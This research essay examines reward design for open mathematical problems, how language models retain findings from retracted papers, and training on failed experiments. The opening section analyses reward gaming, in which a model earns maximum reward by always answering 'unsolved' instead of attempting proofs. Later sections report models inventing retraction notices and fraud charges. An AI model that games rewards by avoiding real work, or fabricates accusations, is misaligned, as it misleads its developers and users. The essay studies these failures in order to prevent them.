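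None of these experiments used real open problems. The simplest extension would be to take a list of them and give a reward of 1 for "unsolved" and 0 for any answer. Suppose a developer does this with 1,000 problems and 2% of the labels are wrong or out of date, slightly below the 2.6% that searches found on the Erdős list. The table compares three models.

| Model's behaviour | Average reward | Share of replies that are really correct |
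|---|---|---|
| Says "unsolved" every time | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gives the published answers to the 20 solved problems, otherwise says "unsolved" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Does the same, and solves ten open problems for the first time | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The first model gets the highest reward because the grader uses the same wrong labels. Even a grader with perfect knowledge of the literature would give it 0.98 for replies that require no mathematics. The third model gets no reward for its ten discoveries, so training would make further discoveries less likely.

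Adding ordinary questions would keep the model from learning to refuse everything. If open problems made up 10% of the training data, a model that refused every question would earn an average reward of only 0.10. But a model could still earn the full reward on open problems by refusing everything that looks like one. SUM is less vulnerable to this because many of its altered problems differ from solvable ones by only a few words. Real open problems would need to be paired with solved problems that resemble them just as closely.

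Fixed labels can also go out of date during training. Wei and colleagues gave their model a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed 256 times. This lowered the model's score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the model learning while the labels stayed the same.

A developer could use a proof assistant instead of labels. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a system that loses one point for every step until the proof assistant Lean accepts the whole proof, which encourages short proofs. This reward would fail if the model could declare a problem unsolved without penalty, because quitting immediately would score higher than any proof.

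A better version might give a reward of 1 for a verified proof, 0 for a failed attempt and a small reward for answering "unsolved". But the model would then gain from attempting a problem only if its chance of success exceeded the reward for "unsolved". GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 selected problems in its first attempts, so that reward would have to be below about 0.03. The search agent collapsed at 0.05, though with a different task and a much weaker model.

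The developer could avoid this conflict by letting the model try first and report afterwards. The model would earn 1 point for a verified proof and a small reward for honestly reporting that its attempt failed and giving the date the problem was last known to be open. It would lose points for claiming a proof that the checker rejects. Attempting a proof would then not reduce the model's reward, though the model might learn to make only token attempts. Nobody appears to have tested this design.

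Another option is to reward accurate statements of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true probability of being correct. If that probability is p, the expected reward is p². A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model can't gain by failing on purpose.

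In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, expected calibration error on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, was 0.03 after training with this reward and 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. The improvement carried over to six other datasets, where the average error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either kind of training. The model's confidence on those datasets was still poorly calibrated.

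All these questions had known answers. On open problems, a proof assistant could supply c wherever a formal proof is possible. The table shows what each scheme would give for a reply to a problem labeled "open".

| Reply | Label only | Proof checker only | Proof checker and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsolved", with no attempt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct new proof, 95% confidence | 0 | 1 | 0.998 |
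| Wrong proof, 95% confidence | 0 | 0 | −0.903 |
| Wrong proof, 3% confidence | 0 | 0 | −0.001 |

Of the three rewards, only the confidence reward distinguishes a doubtful proof presented as certain from one presented as doubtful. The model loses almost no reward by offering a doubtful proof as doubtful, and a correct new proof earns nearly the full reward. However, neither scheme with a checker rewards the model for reporting a problem's status, so the developer would have to teach that separately, with dated examples or practice in searching the literature.

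## Retracted papers: what models retain and whether warnings in the text work

Unlike an open problem, a retracted paper contains an answer, usually stated with confidence, that the journal has since withdrawn. A model trained on the paper may learn the finding without learning about the withdrawal. Because publishers mark retracted papers with a notice, these papers might teach a model how published claims go wrong. Whether they do depends on what a retraction means and on whether the model learns from the notice during training.

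### What a retraction means

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, describes retraction as a way to alert readers to articles so flawed that "their findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon" (quoted in *Amending the Scientific Record*). COPE (2020) also lists many grounds other than unreliable findings, including plagiarism, unethical research, duplicate publication, copyright infringement, manipulated peer review and undisclosed conflicts of interest. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* mentions newer grounds, such as unverifiable authorship and reviews whose conclusions rely on retracted studies.

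In February, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a digest from a website that tracks retractions, reported that a journal had withdrawn the largest trial of the drug leucovorin for autism. A reanalysis had found errors in the data and failed to replicate the results. That September, the site reported that an Elsevier journal had retracted more than 100 papers over authorship issues and editors' conflicts of interest. The first retraction removes evidence for a specific claim, while the second gives reason to doubt how the journal vetted the papers but doesn't identify an error in any of them.

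*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) treats a claim whose evidence has been retracted as unknown unless other research has shown it to be true or false. A model should therefore often reply that the study was retracted and doesn't support the claim, without calling the claim false.

The reason for a retraction can be hard to establish. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), a post on the publisher MDPI's blog, sorted the retractions of 2025 by their most serious breach. Manipulated peer review and paper mills, which sell authorship of fraudulent manuscripts, accounted for 43%, citation abuses for 23%, and manipulated images or data for 15%. The last figure probably understates how many papers had bad data, because a paper-mill product with invented results would count under the first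 heading. The post adds that publishers sometimes keep notices vague for fear of legal claims. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, similarly complained in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that some notices give little information beyond the fact of the retraction. She also said that mass retractions sometimes include papers by researchers who had no part in the fraud.

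### How many there are

Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time, according to Nature's *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (2023). The main public list is the Retraction Watch Database, whose staff review each entry by hand. At the end of 2023, the database had 45,000 entries and a backlog (Retraction Watch, 2023), while Nature put total retractions above 50,000. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly works, acquired the database that year and made it free. By mid-November 2026, Retraction Watch counted over 68,000 retractions.

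Bradford notes in *Rising Retraction Rates* that the database also contains corrected papers, reinstated papers and expressions of concern, which are warnings journals issue when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer who treated every entry as withdrawn would mislabel these. Each year's retractions amount to less than 1% of the biomedical papers published that year, but two specialists Bradford interviewed think journals should retract more. The absence of a notice is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

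### What models know about retractions

In September 2024, Thelwall and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 prominent articles that journals had retracted, corrected or flagged, or that had drawn serious criticism elsewhere. They asked it to grade each article's research from one to four stars, and repeated the request 30 times per article. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles averaged between three and four stars. Only eight articles had drawn their first serious criticism after the model's training data ended, so the training cutoff explains little of these results.

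The researchers also accidentally submitted two articles with the retraction notice in place of the abstract. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may have scored them low because they were retracted, or because the notices contained no research to rate.

They then took 61 claims from retracted articles, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical breaches, and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About 66% of the replies called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1% called it false. In all ten replies, for example, the model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of this species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the article in 2012.

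Most of the other endorsements are harder to judge. One claim was that lawns left unmown in May have more pollinators. This may be true, and a model could endorse it without having been trained on the paper. The study included no invented claims or comparable claims from sound papers, so it can't show how much the retracted papers contributed. The model's answers consistently expressed doubt about five claims, all related to health. Three concerned COVID-19, and Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model either had been trained on a great deal of text about these topics or had special safeguards for them.

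A model grading an article isn't asked whether it was retracted, so its answers might not show everything it retained about retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models directly about retraction, without web access. He used 161 of the prominent articles, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

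| Model | Retracted articles recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The models tended to recognise the same articles. All three recognised 14, where independent guessing at these rates would give about 0.5, and none recognised 125. They had evidently learned something about a few retractions, probably those discussed most in their training texts. They may know of more retractions than they reported, because the prompt asked for an answer "from its title and abstract" and they often replied that the text provided gave no sign of a retraction. But Thelwall chose famous cases, so the models are probably worse at recognising ordinary retracted papers.

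When a model did identify a retraction, its detailed explanations were usually wrong. Gemma correctly identified a paper on near-room-temperature superconductivity as retracted, but gave "data fabrication" as a reason. According to the official notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing, and others had questioned its resistance data. A model that adds a charge of fraud from memory goes beyond the evidence, even though it appears to be acknowledging a scientific failure.

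Thelwall also tested 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. Given the full text, the models wrongly said an article was retracted 55 times and answered correctly 48,977 times, though about half of the replies contained no usable answer. Given only the title and abstract, they made 28 such errors. Some came with an invented notice, including one that accused a real article of plagiarism and mathematical errors and was signed on behalf of an editor-in-chief. A model that always answered "not retracted" would make none of these errors, so the low rate mostly reflects how rarely the models said an article was retracted.

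The models couldn't have worked out which articles were retracted by looking for mistakes. When Thelwall asked Gemma whether the articles contained clear errors of method, it found some in at least 97% of the articles in every journal. Like a birthday in the theory of Kalai and colleagues, retraction status is a fact that a model must either have learned individually or be able to look up.

Models are more likely to wrongly flag a paper as retracted when its author's name is notorious. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. It included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher, 50 of his papers that have not been retracted, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified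 fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

The chatbots therefore seem to have judged papers partly by their author, a superficial reason to hedge. The full texts in Thelwall's test omitted the authors' names, which may partly explain the difference. Three months later, Metze's team repeated the test with seven of the chatbots and got a new kind of reply, for example that a paper was "worth double-checking". Metze considered such replies useless because the user had asked the chatbot to do the checking.

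### Tools that search

A model with web access could find a retraction notice, but in tests from 2025 many tools didn't. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five recently retracted. For each article, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant papers and a summary of the article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

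| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct | Articles that appeared in topic overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three are designed for research, yet they did worst. The study compared whole products, so it can't show how much search itself helped. It does suggest that tools need access to the current status of scientific papers as well as to the papers themselves.

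An MIT Technology Review article, excerpted by beSpacific, supports the same conclusion. In June 2025, the magazine's reporters asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit used 5 of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus's cofounder said that its search engine had lacked good retraction data until recently, and the company has since added some.

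Tools can do better when a retraction is easy to find. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* found that several tools, including "deep research" modes that read many web pages, flagged a well-publicised retraction. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that Consensus returned a retracted article without a warning but linked to the publisher's page, where a banner announced the retraction. A tool that opened that page before answering could have reported the retraction.

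### Training on documents marked as false

The audits don't establish whether the notices were missing from the training data or the models learned the findings despite them. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility with invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming.

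For each of six claims, they generated varied documents that presented it as true. They then made a second version, with several sentences before and after the text warning that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim. To measure belief, they asked 50 questions per claim, some indirect, and counted the answers that treated the claim as true.

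| What the model received | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| Neither documents nor training | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that also gave the true facts | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without fine-tuning | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points. Belief remained about as high when a warning came directly before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. The model could still interpret the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model's belief rose from 12% to over 97% even when the documents called a claim fictional or gave it a 3% chance of being true.

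Adding corrections, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, helped more. It reduced belief to 39.9%, though belief stayed higher for the more plausible claims. Putting the negation inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked best. The researchers tested this on two claims, and belief was 0% for one and 7% for the other, which was that an invented man was "not a dentist". In open conversation the model denied that he was a dentist, but it sometimes filled a gap in a sentence with "dentist", apparently because training had linked him with the word. Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped the model from learning to predict the words about dentistry.

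The way models learn partly explains this. Training on "Ed Sheeran won the gold medal" makes those words more likely wherever the subject comes up. A warning in another sentence leaves those words unchanged, whereas writing "did not win" makes the negation part of what the model learns to predict.

Mayne and colleagues argue that models are also biased towards storing such claims as true. To test this, they trained a model on documents that described an invented eruption of Vesuvius and carried warnings, together with answers to 150 questions that didn't endorse the claim. The model learned to deny the eruption and predicted new such documents just as well as a model that believed in the eruption. But when the researchers continued training on the documents without the answers, belief quickly returned. Developers normally train on questions and answers after pretraining, so a correction at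 that stage might last longer than in this experiment, where the documents came last.

Informal tests have looked for warnings that work better. In one, attributing the story to a known fiction writer, or having a credible expert deny it, lowered belief more than simply saying the document was false. But the test used only one claim, and the experimenter later concluded that the result was largely due to differences in phrasing and to the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim.

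### From invented claims to real retractions

The problem could be smaller or larger for real retractions than in this experiment. Mayne and colleagues trained each model on many documents about one claim, whereas a retracted paper is a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, so a model may retain little of it. A corpus can also include news reports, reviews and later studies that directly contradict the paper. Critics of the experiment have pointed out that models identify Harry Potter as fictional, which would be surprising if signals that a text is untrue had no effect in pretraining. Mayne and colleagues reply that many documents mention in passing that the books are fiction, which is different from attaching a warning to a story.

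They also mention a test outside the paper in which half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero. This may be why models don't generally repeat Andrew Wakefield's suggestion about vaccines and autism, since a great many texts state plainly that vaccines do not cause autism. Few retracted papers attract nearly as much attention.

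Other differences make real retractions harder. Corpora may contain copies of a paper that predate its retraction and carry no notice. Retracted findings are also more plausible than the claim that Ed Sheeran won a gold medal, and in the experiment corrections worked least well on plausible claims. In a rough early check, the researchers found cases in which a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, but mentioned the retraction when asked about the study by name. They don't treat these cases as proof, because they couldn't separate the effect of the notice from that of unmarked copies and commentary.

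The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a notice, but it can't show how often real retracted papers give models false beliefs. It also gives little reason to think labelled retractions would teach humility more widely. The researchers ran a small test of whether examples about other claims could teach models to heed such warnings, with mixed or negative results.

### Removing, labelling, rewriting and looking up

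A developer can match a corpus against the Retraction Watch Database and delete the retracted papers, which would remove little text. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, says that retracted articles should stay public and carry a clear label. That rule protects the scientific record for people who read the label with the article, and deleting a training copy leaves that record intact. But deletion misses archived copies, as well as the Wikipedia pages and later papers that repeat the finding. It also discards sound results from papers withdrawn for procedural reasons. If the developer deletes the retraction notices too, the model will be less likely to recognise the study when a user asks about it.

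Adding a retraction notice to the text preserves the most information and is easy to automate, but the Qwen results suggest that a model would learn the retracted finding almost as readily as without the notice. Notices are more useful in documents that a model will read in its prompt.

Rewriting claims to put the negation in the same sentence worked best in the fine-tuning experiment, but an accurate rewrite depends on why the journal retracted the paper.

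| Reason for retraction | Accurate rewrite |
|---|---|
| Other evidence shows that the claim is false | "*Acinonyx kurteni* is not a real species of cheetah. Its only fossil is a forgery." |
| The data are unreliable, and no other study settles the question | "No reliable evidence from this trial shows that the drug works." |
| The paper duplicates an earlier one | The finding stays as it is, with a reference to the earlier paper. |
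| Someone manipulated the peer review | "The paper did not receive a proper independent review, so its result needs checking." |

Changing every claim to "X is false" would create new errors in all but the first case. The experiment tested plain denials, so it isn't clear that a model would learn "no reliable evidence shows X" equally well. It might retain only the association with X. Using a language model for the rewriting adds another risk, because the models in Thelwall's audit invented reasons for retractions. That model would need the actual retraction notice, and a person would have to decide how to handle vague notices.

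**Checking at answering time.** As with open problems, a lookup can catch changes that happen after training, which the other three methods can't. A tool can check the identifier of every paper it plans to cite against the free database and put any notice in the model's prompt. Models handle warnings much better there. Even with the notice in the prompt, belief in the invented claims averaged 15.3%, so the tool should also show the notice to the user. Lookup fails when a model states a finding from memory without citing a paper, because there is no identifier to check.

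Removal and lookup therefore complement each other. A developer could delete papers whose data are known to be unreliable, keep a separate, dated record of each retraction and the reason for it, and check every paper the model cites. Rewriting takes more care, so it makes most sense for false claims that are already widespread, which deleting one paper wouldn't remove from the corpus.

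## Negative results: training on experiments that failed

Unlike retracted papers, many failed experiments leave no text because the researchers never wrote them up. A model trained on the experiments that were written up may expect success too often, and some researchers have tried training on failures instead.

### The missing results

Some psychology journals accept papers called Registered Reports based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports, plausibly because the format reduces practices that produce false positives or reduces publication bias, the tendency to publish studies according to their results. Researchers may also choose the format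 for hypotheses they are less sure of, so unpublished results may not explain the whole gap.

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 survey experiments from a US programme that reviewed every proposal and required samples large enough to detect the expected effects.

| Result | Share of all studies | Share of these published (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
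| Strong (all or most hypotheses supported) | 41% | 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | 50% |
| Null (all or most hypotheses not supported) | 22% | 20% |

At these rates, 100 studies would lead to about 47 publications, four of them with null results. Null results would fall from 22% of the studies to about 9% of the publications.

Null results went unpublished mainly because researchers never wrote up 65% of them, rather than because journals rejected them. Among the studies that were written up, whether a study was published had no significant relationship with its result. Of 26 researchers who explained in detail why they had written no paper, 15 thought a null result had no chance of publication and nine had prioritized other work. Two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. In those two cases, a model could learn only from the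 weaker study, because the stronger one that contradicted it was never written up.

Some published successes are also unreliable. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates how likely findings that barely reach statistical significance are to reach it again in a replication of the same size. The estimated chance is below 5% for 20% of such findings in experimental economics, 30% in psychology and 77% in experimental social science.

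### Do models expect too much success?

In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Sungmin Lee (2026) argues that a language model trained on the published literature learns a distorted picture of science in which most experiments succeed. This could happen because papers that say "We tested whether the drug improves recovery" usually go on to report that it did, so training makes that continuation more likely. If the model relies on the same pattern to estimate a new trial's chance of success, the estimate will be too high.

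But training text also contains general statements about failure. For example, Lee quotes a statement that over 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. A model could base its estimate on statements like this, so the bias in the literature doesn't necessarily carry over to the estimate. Lee's paper contains no data on whether it does.

In one of the closest tests so far, models were too pessimistic. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials had been completed. Each model's average forecast was between 66% and 71%, but 75% of the trials had been completed.

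This isn't quite a test of Lee's claim, because a trial can run to completion and find that the drug doesn't work. The models could also recall some of the outcomes. Given only the design, they could produce the exact registry number for 43 to 69% of the trials, so their training data evidently included those trials. Their recall was biased towards failure, and 30 to 53% of the trials that a model recalled as terminated had been completed.

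In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked the more relevant question of whether a treatment would do significantly better than the alternative, using only trials with no public results before a cutoff date. On these questions in the summer 2025 set, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 68% for a small neural network trained on past trials. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each type of outcome, so it doesn't show whether the models tended to overpredict success.

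Language models show no general optimism when they predict the results of machine-learning experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five models predict how 269 changes to a program would affect its score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time. All five underestimated large effects, but their predictions for changes with no effect averaged close to zero. They might have been more optimistic if the prompt had not warned them that changes sometimes make the score worse.

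Other studies have found some evidence of optimism. According to Bansal and colleagues, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that models overestimate the size of effects in social science experiments, which is the error we would expect publication bias to cause. *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of forecasts in varied scenarios, found that 14 of 16 models leaned towards good outcomes, while the other two, both from Anthropic, leaned towards bad ones. Developers train their models on much the same scientific literature, so the literature alone is unlikely to explain this difference, and later training may matter more.

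Two other studies don't settle the question. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas worked better. Existing models did no better than chance, but their choices don't show whether they expected both ideas to succeed. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) had models simulate the participants in 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best F1 was 77%. If "replicable" was the class scored, labelling all 14 studies replicable would have given 78%.

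So models don't consistently overrate success. The clearest test would be to ask a model for the probability that the treatment works in each of a set of trials that ended after its training, then compare the average forecast with the actual success rate.

### Failed reactions in chemistry

Even if models aren't generally too optimistic, records of failure might help them predict which experiments will fail. Chemists have worked on this for at least a decade. Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016) used failed experiments to train a model that predicted successful reactions for making new materials. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) report that this model did better than human intuition. They applied the idea to a language model in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*.

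Toniato and colleagues started with a model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction from its ingredients. It had been trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents, written as strings of characters. They then used a small dataset of reactions in which a halogen atom attaches to a ring-shaped molecule. The dataset contained only successful reactions, so they made 748 negative examples by moving the halogen atom to a wrong position. These examples were realistic mistakes, though they didn't come from failed laboratory experiments.

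The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the successful reactions in the ordinary way. For another copy, they trained a classifier to distinguish successful reactions from negative ones, then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions that the classifier classified as successful. The table gives accuracy on 164 test reactions, averaged over five ways of dividing the data.

| Successful reactions in training | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with 748 negatives |
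|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With only 22 successful reactions to train on, fine-tuning didn't improve the original model, while reinforcement learning improved it by 3.6 percentage points, or about six test reactions. With 220 successful reactions, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. The failures helped when successes were scarce, but adding 198 successes helped far more than adding 748 failures.

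The researchers also used real laboratory results, counting a reaction as negative if it yielded 1% or less of the product. When successes were scarce, the model trained with reinforcement learning had the right product among its top ten predictions for 44.1% of test reactions, compared with 42.7% for the one trained with fine-tuning.

Both comparisons changed the training method as well as the data. *FREA* (2026), a study of how well models recognise feasible reactions, better separates the effects of the two. It trained two copies of a model on the same successful reactions with the same schedule, but one copy also learned to rank each real reaction above a generated false one. Adding the false reactions raised the average AUC from 0.714 to 0.752. Each copy was trained only once, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

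Including varied experiments in the training data may matter as much as including failed ones. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a 2022 study that tried to predict reaction results from tens of thousands of published reactions. The errors were 15% or more, compared with roughly 5% for models trained on systematically varied experiments. For one reaction type, almost 45,000 of 75,600 records used the same reagent. Adding a few thousand varied examples improved the predictions substantially, so a developer would gain little from collecting thousands of nearly identical failures.

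Data on real failures is also hard to obtain. Mara Graziani, who led the study by Toniato and colleagues, says in IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* that chemists already accept the value of negative data but have few places to publish it. Some researchers therefore infer the missing negative results, as in *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026). This can improve predictions, but the inferred failures are guesses because nobody ran the experiments.

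### Learning from failures alone

When a model never succeeds at a task, ordinary reinforcement learning has no successes to strengthen. A developer could instead train the model to make its failed attempts less likely, but doing only this for long destroys what the model learned in pretraining. *BaNEL* (Sangyun Lee, Amos and Fanti, 2025) proposes a way around this problem.

Their method, Bayesian Negative Evidence Learning, trains a second model on the failed attempts, so that it gives a high probability to anything that resembles them. The original model then proposes many new candidates, and the method ranks them by

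probability under the original model ÷ probability under the failure model

The procedure keeps the highest-ranked candidates and discards the rest. Testing the remaining candidates produces more failures, and the procedure repeats. If the original success rate is s, and the procedure discards a fraction d of the model's output without losing any successes, the success rate among the remaining candidates rises to s/(1 − d). Discarding 90% of the output would therefore multiply the success rate by ten.

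In one experiment, a model had to write addition problems that a separate, small model got wrong. BaNEL raised the average success rate from 0.04% to 11.1%, although the median of five runs was 4.9%. In another, a model trained to draw zeros had to draw a six that exactly matched one in a target set. The success rate rose 13,500-fold, but only from about 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻²¹, so in practice the model would still never succeed. The third used six school mathematics questions that a small language model almost always failed. BaNEL beat the strongest alternative on four, reached a similar success rate with fewer attempts on one, and did worse on one.

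These are small tasks. The success rate tended to peak and then fall as training continued, so a developer without any successes can't tell when to stop. The method also depends on what the original model has learned from good examples, such as how to write a valid addition problem.

### From better predictions to admitting ignorance

None of these experiments tested whether training on failures makes a model more willing to say that it doesn't know. The halogen test set contained only successful reactions, so the model had to name a product for each one but didn't have to predict whether a reaction would work. BaNEL makes a model search better without teaching it to describe what it can't do. Such a description would be useful to users, but in the addition experiment the researchers had to write it themselves after looking at the problems BaNEL found. They worked out that the other model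 failed on numbers with leading zeros and on sums with a lot of carrying.

A first step towards connecting the two would be to have the model state a probability of success for each experiment, including those that failed. The confidence reward that Damani and colleagues tested would suit this, because each probability could be scored against the laboratory result.

Besides giving good probabilities, the model should recognize when it has no good basis for one. If similar reactions work half the time, it should report a 50% chance, but if it knows nothing about reactions of that kind, it should say so. To test whether training on failures teaches this humility, researchers could train one copy of a model on failures and another on the same number of extra successes, then ask both about familiar and unfamiliar types of reaction. If it does, the first copy should be better at saying when it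 lacks evidence, ideally on questions outside chemistry too.

The comparison should also include simpler remedies. Fezzi rescaled the forecasts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash using trials with known outcomes, which raised its average forecast from 67% to the correct 75%. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, improved from 0.223 to 0.148. The rescaling added no information about individual trials and didn't improve the model's ability to rank them. A sample of known outcomes can therefore correct a general bias towards success or failure, without a large collection of failed experiments.

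### Lee's proposed experiments

Sungmin Lee expects records of failure to help only if they distinguish between kinds of failure, and proposes three classes:

| Class | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: flawed method | The study couldn't properly test the hypothesis | The sample was too small, or the researchers used the wrong statistical test |
| B: sound null result | A good study found no effect | A large, well-run trial in which the drug made no difference |
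| C: ambiguous | Nobody can tell which of the two it was | A reviewer can't tell whether the effect is absent or the researchers made a mistake |

An experiment can fail because of a fault in the program rather than in the idea being tested. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, two models implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result. Some of the others failed in only one version, for example because a model had set a time limit that ended training early. Recording only "this idea failed" would wrongly attribute such a failure to the idea.

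Lee's first proposed experiment would ask models to predict the success of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available at the start. The second would repeat this with five kinds of material in the prompt:

| Condition | Material in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Related trials that succeeded |
| C | Related trials that failed |
| D | Both |
| E | Both, with each failure classified by cause |

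Lee predicts that forecasts will be worse with successes alone than with no material, better with both successes and failures than with failures alone, and best with classified failures. The experiment would test the use of records in a prompt, and training on them could have a different effect.

The design has two weaknesses. Completed trials may be in the models' training data, as Fezzi found, so the experiment should use trials that ended after that data was collected. The main measure, AUC, can't detect general optimism, because raising every forecast by ten percentage points doesn't change the order of the trials. The Brier score and the average forecast would both reveal the change.

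Wang and colleagues have already tested something close to condition D by giving models the results of about 15 similar trials for each question. This raised o3-mini's macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the possible answers) for predicting whether trials would meet their endpoints from 68 to 77 on the winter set. On the summer set, the score fell slightly, from 60 to 59. When the extra results led a model to a wrong answer, it had usually overlooked an important difference between the trials. The study didn't separate successes from failures, so most of Lee's predictions remain untested.

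### When a failure teaches the wrong lesson

Small studies show why the cause of a failure matters. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, and a trial gives it to 20 patients and a placebo to another 20. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the trial has only about a 10% chance of detecting the benefit. If 12 treated patients and 10 untreated patients recover, the observed difference equals the true benefit, but the result is null. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −21 to +41 percentage points, so it is compatible with both a harmful drug and an extremely good one.

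The table shows how much a null result should change the opinion of someone who initially gives the drug a 50% chance of having this benefit and a 50% chance of having no effect.

| Patients per group | Chance of a null result if the drug works | Chance of a null result if it has no effect | Chance that it works, after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| 520 | 10% | 95% | 10% |

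The small trial provides almost no evidence against the drug, while the large one provides a good deal. Repeating the small trial and counting the null results hardly helps. Ten small trials of a drug that works would produce nine null results on average, and ten of a useless drug would produce nine and a half. A model trained on ten summaries, nine of which say that the drug didn't help, could easily learn that the drug doesn't work. A developer might mistake this false pessimism for humility because the model's answers would sound cautious.

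Trial registries could cause the same problem. In Fezzi's full dataset, 434 trials had stopped early, but lack of efficacy or futility was the stated reason for only 15.7%. Trouble recruiting patients accounted for 28.1%, and administrative, business or funding reasons for another 16.6%. If a developer labelled every stopped trial "the drug failed", many of the labels would have no basis.

A failed chemical reaction may show only that the ingredients don't react under the conditions tried. *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* describes a test on 11 pairs of ingredients that had previously failed to react. Six pairs had failed under one set of conditions, and three had failed under 24 sets. The researchers used a model to rank 1,092 combinations of catalyst, base and solvent, then tried the top four for each pair. Ten of the 11 pairs gave a yield above 10%.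 A model that had learned from the earlier failures that these ingredients don't react would have discouraged the experiment.

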